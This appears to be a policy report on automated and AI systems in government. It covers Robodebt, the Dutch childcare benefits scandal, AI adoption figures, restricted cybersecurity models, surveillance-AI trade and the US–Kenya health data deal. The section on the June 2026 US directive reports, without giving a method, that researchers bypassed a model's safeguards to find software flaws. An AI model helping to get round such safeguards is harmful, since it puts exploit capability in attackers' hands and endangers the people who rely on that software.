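Critics who blame poor accountability argue that an agency's staffing matters less than whether a court, legislature or ombudsman can force it to correct its mistakes. They cite Australia's welfare department and the Dutch tax office, which both demanded large sums that people didn't owe. The hypothetical ministry has two people who can work with data, while these agencies had thousands of staff, detailed tax records and their own lawyers.

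Proponents of this view also doubt that outsiders are the main cause. Australia wanted to recover overpaid benefits, and Dutch politicians were demanding a crackdown on fraud. Governments that import face recognition after unrest at home are also pursuing their own aims.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a programme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefit payments. According to Services Australia, the department's successor, it began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several official names until late 2019. An independent public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. The programme calculated debts with simple arithmetic and no machine learning, so the case is evidence about automated decisions in general, not AI specifically.

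The department compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and nobody explained why, the department could spread the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. But entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the method was reliable only for people with steady pay.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job. For the second half she receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight and correctly reports no earnings. In this invented example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

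| Period | Actual pay per fortnight | Pay assumed by averaging | Benefit received | Benefit due on the assumed pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | Not claimed |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$150 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and send her a bill for A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her pay during the months she worked, but she claimed no benefit then, so that error does not reduce the bill.

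Someone who received a Robodebt letter could disprove the debt with old payslips if they still had them. The department looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. A letter sent in 2016 could therefore concern wages from five years earlier. Some people couldn't reply because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department was supposed to exempt some vulnerable people or give them extra help, but the markers that identified them often lapsed.

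*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government often used private debt collectors. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

Early warnings came from tribunal members, who repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, and from heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept pursuing everyone else's. It did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, nearly five years after the pilot began. The courts found the scheme unlawful that year.

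Katherine Prygodicz, whom the department had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, launched a class action. The government settled in 2020 and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The New Daily reported that the settlement was worth A$1.2 billion.

The inquiry then uncovered information that the earlier settlement had not accounted for. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each. The government expects to pay the compensation before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News puts the programme's total cost to the government at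 more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had wrongly recovered. Some people went without food because of the debts, and some died by suicide.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents with modest incomes can receive an advance from the state for part of their childcare costs, and the tax office checks their claims afterwards. The Dutch parliament requested the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) from the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law. The opinion draws on inquiries by the Dutch ombudsman and parliament to explain what went wrong.

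The tax office read the law as "all or nothing". Suppose a parent received €9,000 for the year and had to contribute €3,000 herself, but could prove only €2,800 of it. A proportionate rule might have required her to return €600, since a fifteenth of her contribution was unproven. Under the tax office's reading, she owed the full €9,000. Some actual demands reached about €30,000 for a single year, and the office could go back five years.

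A risk-scoring model influenced which parents faced these checks. It learned from past correct and incorrect applications, then scored new applications and changes to existing ones. According to a letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, the office used it each month from April 2013 to November 2019 for both childcare and housing benefits. The highest-scoring applications went to staff, who held back payment until they had checked them and decided for themselves who qualified.

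From 2014 to 2019 the model sent about 79,000 people's applications for these manual checks. It disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. Its indicators included whether the applicant was Dutch and how long they had held a citizen service number, which helped to show how long they had lived in the country. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory and fined the finance minister €2.75 million (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

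Checks could be ruinous because of the "all or nothing" rule, under which a parent with a missing receipt could lose a whole year's allowance. The model made the scandal discriminatory. If the office had chosen parents at random, it would have spread the harm more evenly, but the parents it checked would still have faced the same rule.

The office became harsher after the 2013 exposure of a criminal ring that had been claiming housing and healthcare benefits. A new anti-fraud team assumed that 80% of recipients were "bad". It stopped payments to whole groups of parents, and eventually found no fraud in its best-known investigation, of a single childminding agency. Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. In 94% of cases the label was unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded their reasons,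 or had never told the parents why.

Many parents appealed, and some won. The tax office then took those cases to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which upheld the "all or nothing" rule. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but the government did not actively offer it. That year the tax office's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, warned of serious problems in an internal memo, which parliament did not receive in full until December 2020.

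Lawyers, journalists and individual members of parliament kept up the pressure. In October 2019, six years after the anti-fraud team began work, the Council of State reversed its position. The government resigned in January 2021 over the findings of a parliamentary inquiry. Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to parliament's finance committee. Victims who completed a full assessment received an average of €40,400. The whole compensation programme, including other forms of help, had cost €6.9 billion. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that its budget was approaching €12 billion by October 2026. The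 cost may rise further. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about a ruling published in November that holds the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children.

### How capacity made the harm larger

The hypothetical ministry could not have run Robodebt, which required annual income records for most adults, a way to match them with years of benefit payments, and debt collectors who could find people. The ministry can wrongly stop the widow's benefit, but it would struggle to recover five years of past payments from her. Under Robodebt, Australia's government collected about 43% of the money it wrongly demanded.

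The Dutch case supports the same point more directly. The Venice Commission notes that the tax office took until 2011 to build its capacity and introduce a computer system for checking claims on a larger scale. Before then, it could not have applied the same harsh rule to as many families.

Palmen's memo gave her superiors a clear internal warning more than two years before the court changed course, and they had enough staff to act on it. Australia's department had a similar warning each time it lost at a tribunal. More capacity could also have prevented the harm, and in the Netherlands legal capacity nearly did, since a ministry without lawyers might never have produced the memo. But if there had been more auditors or data scientists, the same managers would probably have ignored their warnings too.

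Both agencies probably could have tested their systems and stopped them, so neither case is clearly a risk shift, which requires a system to arrive before supervision does. The loss still fell on people far less able to bear it than the governments that pressed for the checks, so a test based on missing supervision will exclude some serious harm.

### Why strong checks worked so late

A commentary in The Conversation credits Robodebt's remedy to community activism, investigative journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid. The official watchdogs have a more mixed record. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), notes that the inquiry made damning comments about the offices of Australia's ombudsman and information commissioner. In the Netherlands, the parliamentary inquiry found that the administrative courts had for years helped keep the harsh rule in place,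 beyond what the law required.

Australia and the Netherlands both had independent courts and a free press. If accountability reliably prevented this kind of harm, they should have been among the last places to suffer it. A Council of Europe press release, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), concludes that the country's rule-of-law mechanisms "eventually" worked, but by then many parents had spent years repaying money they didn't owe. The two cases support the narrower claim that accountability influences how long the harm lasts and whether anyone is held responsible for it.

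Agencies caused part of the delay by controlling what their overseers could see. Dutch officials apparently left general instructions out of the files they gave to the courts, and the first version of Palmen's memo to reach parliament omitted the most important passages. Courts get even less information where an agency keeps few records or no law requires it to hand them over.

Public exposure doesn't guarantee lasting reform either. In October 2026 Australia's government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation for unlawfully suspended welfare payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). Some of those suspensions may predate the inquiry's report, but they make Robodebt harder to dismiss as a single lapse.

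### Preventing errors and repairing them

High capacity did not stop the Australian and Dutch errors before they took effect, but it let both governments compensate people on a large scale afterwards. They could pay for long inquiries, trace people affected years earlier and find billions for compensation. Rwanda, by contrast, had raised only a small fraction of the money for its AI policy by 2023. If a government that poor wrongly billed 400,000 people, the victims might receive very little, even with a court order for full compensation.

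Repairing the harm has strained even the Dutch state. By the end of 2025, courts had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them, nearly four in five. The Council of State concluded in June 2026 that fines for lateness no longer worked as an incentive. The following month, Palmen conceded in a letter (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2026) that the system for compensating further losses could not cope with the number of parents. One of its routes would have needed another ten to twenty years to clear its queue. Hart van Nederland reported in *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) that a foundation running another route was settling about 300 claims a month in September and needed to settle at least 675.

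These delays are the best evidence against blaming poor accountability alone. Dutch courts could order the agency to make decisions and did so thousands of times, but it still could not make them fast enough, and stronger courts would not have given it more caseworkers.

Compensating victims also produces errors. The agency's quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised as victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that, according to the newspaper NRC's sources, the government also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, and that internal documents linked this to delays for real victims. That would be almost half of all recognised victims. Palmen calls NRC's account inaccurate and incomplete, but she has refused to reassess the cases, partly because that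 would cause distress and delay, so nobody can settle the number. Compensation schemes therefore face the same trade-off between inclusion and exclusion errors as welfare formulas.

The harder a system's harm is to reverse, the less a government can rely on courts to repair it afterwards. Some children of affected parents went into foster care, and the government promised to review every such case. In September 2026 EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the full review would not go ahead for now. Even a prompt review could not have restored the years those families spent apart.

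### What comparisons across countries would need to measure

If poor accountability causes the harm, similar systems should make wrong decisions at similar rates in rich and poor countries, but where checks are weak, the errors should last longer and fewer victims should receive compensation. If poor capacity is the cause, weaker agencies should have higher error rates.

Comparing Malawi with Hungary would be a good test because Hungary is much richer but their rule-of-law scores are close. Suppose both used the same kind of formula to award a household benefit. If Malawi made more wrong decisions, that would suggest that capacity matters. If Hungary also took longer than Malawi to correct its errors, that would suggest that accountability has a separate effect.

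Besides rechecking a sample of decisions in each country, researchers would need to record when someone first warned of the problem, when the agency stopped and how much of the loss it repaid. The published figures on Robodebt and the Dutch scandal can't be compared with exclusion error rates from Jordan or Kenya. The Dutch 94% is the share of malice and negligence labels that were unjustified, rather than the share of all benefit decisions that were wrong. Australia's 433,000 is a count of people with illegitimate debts. Poorer countries also have few independent audits that could supply matching figures.

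The two scandals show that a capable state can still cause this kind of harm, but they can't show that low capacity adds nothing to it. Longer delays and less repair are the more plausible prediction, since even well-funded victims' lawyers need a court that will hear them and a treasury that can pay. Equal error rates seem unlikely. Australia's department used a bad formula that turned accurate annual incomes into false debts, and it could have fixed the formula in a day. The hypothetical ministry's register is nine years out of date, and even under a court order the ministry couldn't update it without people to visit the households.

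## Which governments receive which kinds of AI first

Most kinds of AI do not reach weak governments before stronger ones, contrary to what some critics claim, although population-wide scoring and biometric registration may be exceptions. This question is separate from the dispute over capacity and accountability, which is about what happens once a weak government has AI.

| Kind of AI | Who is ahead | Main weakness of the evidence |
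|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | Richer countries | The figures count individuals, not governments |
| Restricted cybersecurity models | The United States, then mostly its allies | Anthropic has not named many of the recipients |
| Surveillance AI | Strong democracies by number of deals, but others buy more than their other high-technology trade would predict | The data end in 2021 and sort countries by regime, not capacity |
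| Population-wide scoring and biometrics | Possibly poorer states | Launch dates and coverage are hard to compare |

### General-purpose chatbots

In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Global AI adoption among working-age people reached 18.8% in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release.

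| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Over the whole period, use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the South is keeping pace in relative terms but not catching up. Microsoft says that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true of the percentage points added in early 2026 (2.8 against 1.3), but the North started from a higher level.

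Internet access explains part of the gap. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. As a share of internet users, AI users make up roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South, which shrinks the gap by about two-fifths. This calculation is rough because the internet figures are older and cover all ages.

Countries that develop AI don't necessarily top the table. In early 2026, the United States ranked 21st, at 31.3%, slightly behind Hungary. The United Arab Emirates, a rich autocracy, ranked first, at 70.1%. Some of the fastest growth since mid-2025 was in poorer Asian countries such as Laos and Cambodia. Microsoft thinks better support for local languages was one of the main reasons for Asia's growth. If so, chatbots can spread through a government's offices after a provider makes a model better at the local language, even if no minister decided to buy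 one.

Microsoft's estimates of AI use are weakest for many of the countries whose governments are most relevant to this question. Microsoft bases the estimates on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. Where it has too little data on a country, it uses the regional average. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, several of which have identical values.

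None of these figures measures government use. A clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a student doing homework, and a ministry's welfare formula isn't counted because it isn't generative AI. The count of Latin American public-sector algorithms that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite is more relevant, but it covers only one region, so it can't show which governments received AI first. Showing that would require inventories from both rich and poor governments that record when each system entered use.

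### Restricted cybersecurity models

Governments did not get equal access to the most capable models of spring 2026. In early April the American company Anthropic announced that about 50 organisations were using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Anthropic did not release it to the public because it would also help attackers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the access programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 named partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed ones.

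The US government also had access, as did the British government's AI Security Institute, which published its own evaluation of the model. Anthropic later offered access to the European Union. Chatham House, a London policy institute, said the rest of the world was excluded.

OpenAI followed in May with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it limited to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, though it also gave the European Commission access. Other governments lost less by missing this model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says it wasn't meant to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5, but mainly refused fewer security requests. For most security work, OpenAI recommended a middle level of access, open to defenders who passed its checks. In June it began letting approved security companies use that level in products for their customers, according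 to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A ministry might therefore get some of the benefit through a supplier without applying to OpenAI itself.

Anthropic widened its programme on 2 June. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were to join once they met its security requirements. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats a list of 14 countries from the Financial Times. India is the only one that isn't a high-income country, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list is incomplete, and the organisations based in these countries need not be government bodies.

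The choice of partners partly explains the pattern. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Only a few African countries have that many inhabitants. The failure of a typical government's payroll or benefits software would affect far fewer people, however badly it hurt the country.

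Governments outside the programme still gain when a partner repairs software they also use. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But a repair protects only those who install it, and Anthropic says checking and patching flaws has become harder than finding them. Attackers can also study a published fix to learn how to break into machines that lack it, so a ministry that is slow to update its computers could be in more danger after a flaw is fixed than before. Glasswing partners are also unlikely to examine a household register that a local contractor wrote for one ministry.

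Doumba describes weak governments being pressed to deploy AI too early. With these models, nobody is pressing them to do that, and the danger is instead that attackers will get similar models while these governments are still waiting for access.

### The US directive of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

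Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

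The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic complied but argued that such a narrow weakness didn't justify recalling the model. It later trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other American and foreign partners.

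The order applied to Germany as much as to Malawi. It probably did little direct harm to public services, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few governments can have come to depend on it. But it showed that one government can remove a model overnight from every buyer abroad, and it may not be the last such intervention. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement between Anthropic and the administration a "fragile truce".

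Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so an agency using Fable 5 could have switched to one of them. A well-staffed agency would first have tested whether the replacement answered citizens' questions as well as Fable 5 had. The hypothetical ministry of social affairs could have switched just as quickly, but with two data staff it would probably have learned about any new errors from complaints.

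In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested its safeguards. Anthropic mentions no other government, so most governments, including rich ones, seem to have had their first chance to test Fable 5 when their citizens could already use it. Even the two governments with early access were checking whether the safeguards would stop cyberattacks, so a health ministry could learn little from the results about the quality of the model's medical advice.

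### How quickly open-weight models follow

No order can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because they can run it on their own computers. When Anthropic investigated Amazon's report, it checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, releases its Kimi models for download.

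The abilities that prompted the order were therefore already available elsewhere, though open-weight models had not necessarily caught up with Mythos 5. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work and that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

In early June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. That would give the first Glasswing partners a lead of roughly 8 to 14 months. The forecast includes models whose weights are not released, so the wait for one that any government can download could be longer. Anthropic also sells security tools, which gives it an interest in making the problem seem urgent. Still, about a year is little time for a government that needs to hire security staff before it can use such a model.

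An open-weight model would protect the ministry from being cut off by Washington, but if the ministry ran the model itself, no provider would watch for misuse or replace a faulty version. The ministry would also need computers powerful enough to run the model and someone to supervise it.

### Surveillance AI

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, identified 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI, mainly face recognition, made between 2008 and 2021. They began with the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the companies in that report and of surveillance companies listed in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and research assistants checked them.

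A country might buy little face recognition because it buys little advanced technology of any kind. To allow for this, the researchers compared surveillance deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genomics equipment. They limited the main analysis to the 100 largest economies and divided those countries by their score on Polity, a scale that runs from autocracy to full democracy.

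| Average number of surveillance AI deals per country | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies made more than twice as many deals on average, partly because they tend to be richer. Among economies of similar size and at similar distances from the seller, weak democracies and autocracies were only about half a percentage point less likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI from a given country, but 3.8 points less likely to import a given type of other advanced technology. So they bought "relatively more" surveillance AI in the sense that the gap between them and comparable strong democracies was smaller for surveillance AI than for other technologies.

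The pattern is stronger for China's exports, where the key coefficient is 0.222. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese companies sold surveillance AI to 40% of strong democracies and 62% of other countries, but sold robots to 90% of both groups. The gap would be 22 percentage points for surveillance AI and zero for robots, which gives a coefficient of 0.22. The real coefficient measures the same kind of extra difference, after adjusting for the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from China.

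The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 42 percentage points, and the interval includes zero when the researchers also adjust for legal systems and religion. For US exports the coefficient is −0.015, which is no detectable lean either way, though the analysis could have missed a modest one. American companies may also not disclose sales to autocracies, so Beraja and colleagues repeated their comparisons of China with the rest of the world without the United States and found very similar results.

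The researchers found no sign that Chinese aid explains the pattern, since countries that received more of it were not more likely to buy China's surveillance AI. That counts against one form of outside pressure but not others, such as Chinese government subsidies for these exports, which they couldn't test for.

The evidence for demand at home is stronger. Among weak democracies and autocracies, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year. Strong democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did imports of surveillance AI from the United States. The researchers also found no increase in deals in the years before unrest, which makes it more likely that unrest prompted the purchases. However, their measure of unrest, which is based on news reports, is broad and counts demands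 and investigations as well as protests and violence.

A government that buys face recognition in the same year as protests probably has little time for independent testing, and it may not want any if it aims to identify protesters. Beraja and colleagues found that countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. They suggest that both may result from a government's wish for more control, without one causing the other. In such a country the technology may work as the government intended, and the people harmed have no court or newspaper able to help them. This situation fits the accountability view better than the capacity view.

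Regime type is also a poor proxy for capacity. The United Arab Emirates is an autocracy that can hire almost any expert, while some poor democracies have almost no technical staff. Domestic investment in AI is a closer proxy, and countries without much of it bought relatively more surveillance AI from China. But private investment doesn't show whether a police force employs anyone who can measure a false-match rate. A better test would be to sort buyers by government effectiveness and see whether the same pattern appears.

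The study doesn't show who bought first, because its averages are based on totals over 14 years. It also provides little evidence about the smallest economies. Outside the main sample, 44 more countries bought surveillance AI, but they account for at most 148 deals, or about three each. Not all small economies are poor, and a low average doesn't rule out early purchases. Laos, for example, bought a "safe city" system from the Chinese company Huawei in 2015.

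### Population-wide scoring and biometrics

Poorer states have a stronger reason than rich ones to build scoring and identity systems that cover nearly everyone. A rich state can usually find most residents' wages in tax records and their identities in birth registers. A government may lack both kinds of record where many people work informally and have no birth certificate. India addressed the lack of identity records with Aadhaar, which registers residents by fingerprint and iris, and Kenya addressed the lack of wage records with the formula that sets its health premiums.

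The Dutch and Australian systems were narrower, covering only people who had claimed benefits, and neither had to estimate a family's income from the roof of its home.

If poorer states did go first, it may be because rich states had little use for such systems, rather than because companies wanted to test them on weaker governments. Both explanations can apply to the same project, since a company may welcome a customer with an unusual need. But the evidence for any exception is still thin. It covers only India and Kenya, and a proper comparison would also need the launch dates and coverage of similar systems in rich countries.

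Going first matters because later buyers can learn from earlier buyers' mistakes. A clinic choosing software to read chest X-rays can look up how it performed elsewhere, as the World Bank did for Maharashtra and Nigeria. But a government that scores its whole population before any richer state has tried it can't learn from errors documented by a country with more auditors.

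## Where the pressure to deploy comes from

A government may launch an AI system before it can supervise it because its leaders want something to show voters, a funder has a budget to spend and results to report, a company wants customers, or a foreign state wants influence. Several of these pressures can be behind a single project, which makes it hard to say who caused an early launch. The best documented example is a health agreement between the United States and Kenya.

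### The US–Kenya health framework

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, and began replacing its health programmes with five-year agreements signed directly with each government. KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) explains that American funding falls under these agreements while the partner government raises its own health spending. Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion and Kenya committed $850 million. Devex's *The US signs first bilateral health deal with Kenya for $1.6 billion* describes the American aim as turning aid recipients into customers.

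The U.S. Government and Government of Kenya's *Cooperation Framework* (2025) set aside $175 million for data systems, about 11% of the American total. The rest was for things such as medicines and technical assistance. The two governments planned to use AI to spot disease outbreaks, advise clinicians and forecast demand for medical supplies. Much of this would run through TaifaCare, Kenya's electronic records system for hospitals and clinics.

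| Plan in the framework | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American money for data systems | $30m | $75m | $50m | $10m | $10m |
| Facilities using TaifaCare | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | No target | No target |
| Frontline health workers paid by the United States | 28,668 | 21,407 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra frontline health workers paid by Kenya | 0 | 0 | 13,293 | 13,293 | 13,293 |

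Kenya's government, not the United States, introduced TaifaCare. It had already installed the system in 1,500 public facilities before the framework added money and dates for expanding it. American funding for data systems would fall to $10 million a year just after the expansion ended, and Kenya would then have to cover the remaining costs of software licences, cloud computing and replacement hardware.

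The framework also funded checks, but they mostly measured Kenya's performance. The United States planned to spend up to $10 million each on surveys of health outcomes in 2027 and 2029, and its auditors could examine records from up to 5% of facilities. Kenya had a target for accurate data entry but none for how often the software gave clinicians bad advice. Kenyan regulators could have tested the software's advice themselves, though the budget had no separate line for such testing.

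The framework also set no explicit penalty for a late TaifaCare rollout. The United States could cut its funding if Kenya failed to spend enough of its own money. Kenya still had an indirect reason to hurry, because the records system had to supply the figures that Kenya would report. Munga and Mosero (2026) argue in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* that the standard American template makes health data a lever for releasing money. So the case is fairly good evidence of pressure to share data, but weaker evidence that the United States forced Kenya to launch AI early.

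### What Kenya agreed to share

A separate data-sharing agreement followed within days. It was to last seven years, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7-year data sharing agreement*, two years longer than the funding. The American template was far more demanding, with 25 years of access under American law alone and ten more if a country ended the agreement, according to Bass's *US Demands Log-In Credentials for Other Countries' Health Data Systems*. Kenya told reporters that it had not signed an agreement to share disease specimens, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*.

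Kenya's negotiators won concessions in the country's health agreement with the United States, which put Kenyan law first in any dispute, kept ownership of the data in Kenya and limited the United States to agreed uses. However, in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*, Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2026) doubt that Kenya could check how the United States used the data. The permitted uses ranged from surveillance to emergency response and were so broad that monitoring them might be impractical.

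Kenya's government said it would share only aggregated and anonymised data. Munga and Mosero reply that analysts can sometimes identify people in such data by combining it with other records. They also worry that the data could be used to train commercial AI models without Kenya's knowledge. The US State Department has said that neither the American government nor private American companies receive personally identifiable information under its health agreements. If that turned out to be wrong, risk would shift onto Kenyan patients even if every AI tool inside Kenya worked well, and Kenya's data protection commissioner might be unable to detect the harm.

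### The court rulings of 2026

Okiya Omtatah, a Kenyan senator and activist, challenged the framework within a week of its signing, and a consumer group brought a similar case. The High Court first suspended the data-sharing provisions and then, on 19 December 2025, the whole framework. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal lifted that suspension. Two months later, while the constitutional challenge was still undecided, Kenyan ministers signed a further grant agreement to carry out the deal (Dawan Africa, *Kenya, US sign KSh206 billion health cooperation deal to boost UHC*, 2026).

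The Court of Appeal gave its reasons in October. The government had argued that a suspension endangered programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the judges agreed that patients could die if treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria stopped. They also feared that the money would go elsewhere before the government's appeal was heard, leaving no programme to revive. They did not decide whether the framework was constitutional.

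Bundling the data terms with medicines made the terms harder to refuse, and an outsider can gain this kind of leverage without making any threat. Kenya could not reject the terms without putting HIV treatment at risk, and its judges faced the same problem when they considered a suspension. The hypothetical ministry of social affairs, by contrast, could have turned down the foundation's scoring system and lost only that system.

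On 8 December 2026 the High Court ruled on the main question and nullified both agreements with immediate effect. Justice Patricia Nyaundi found that the government had not given the public a meaningful say. She treated the framework as binding, although its text denied creating any legal obligations, according to *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026) by KELIN, the Kenyan health-rights group that Maleche heads. She refused the government's request to suspend the ruling for 30 days for diplomatic and legislative consultations, ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reported.

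According to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026), the consumer group had argued that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall data or oversee its use once it was abroad. The reported grounds for the ruling, however, concern how the government reached the agreements, so similar terms might survive if ministers consulted the public first. Kenya's courts did stop the deal, but not until a year after the president had celebrated it in Washington, and they had no assurance that the United States would keep paying for the medicines.

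### Governments that refused or held out

By late 2026 the United States had signed 36 America First bilateral health agreements, worth at least $26.7 billion, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. Some governments did not accept the first offer, and the results show how much freedom those governments had.

Zimbabwe refused a US health funding deal, partly because it objected to sharing sensitive health data. Associated Press' *US to end health aid to Zimbabwe after funding talks collapse* reported that the United States then said it would wind down its health aid. The United States had given the country nearly $2 billion since 2006. Ghana stopped talks over a US health deal worth about $109 million. An anonymous government source said that American negotiators had become "hostile" and applied "pressure", according to DW's *Why Ghana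 walked away from a US health deal* (2026). Ghana had published no official account when DW reported this, so the claim rests on an unnamed source from one side.

Zambia got better terms by waiting. In a leaked draft, the United States offered $1.012 billion over five years and asked for ten years of data sharing and 25 years of information on dangerous pathogens, according to Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe back away from prescriptive US health deals*. American officials also considered publicly withdrawing support from Zambia "on a massive scale", according to a leaked State Department memo quoted in JURIST's *HRW*, a report on research by Human Rights Watch. But in October 2026 Zambia signed for $1.52 billion, about 50% more than in the draft. The two governments had removed the clauses on patient data and specimens, as Zimba (2026) reported in *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health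 financing pact*.

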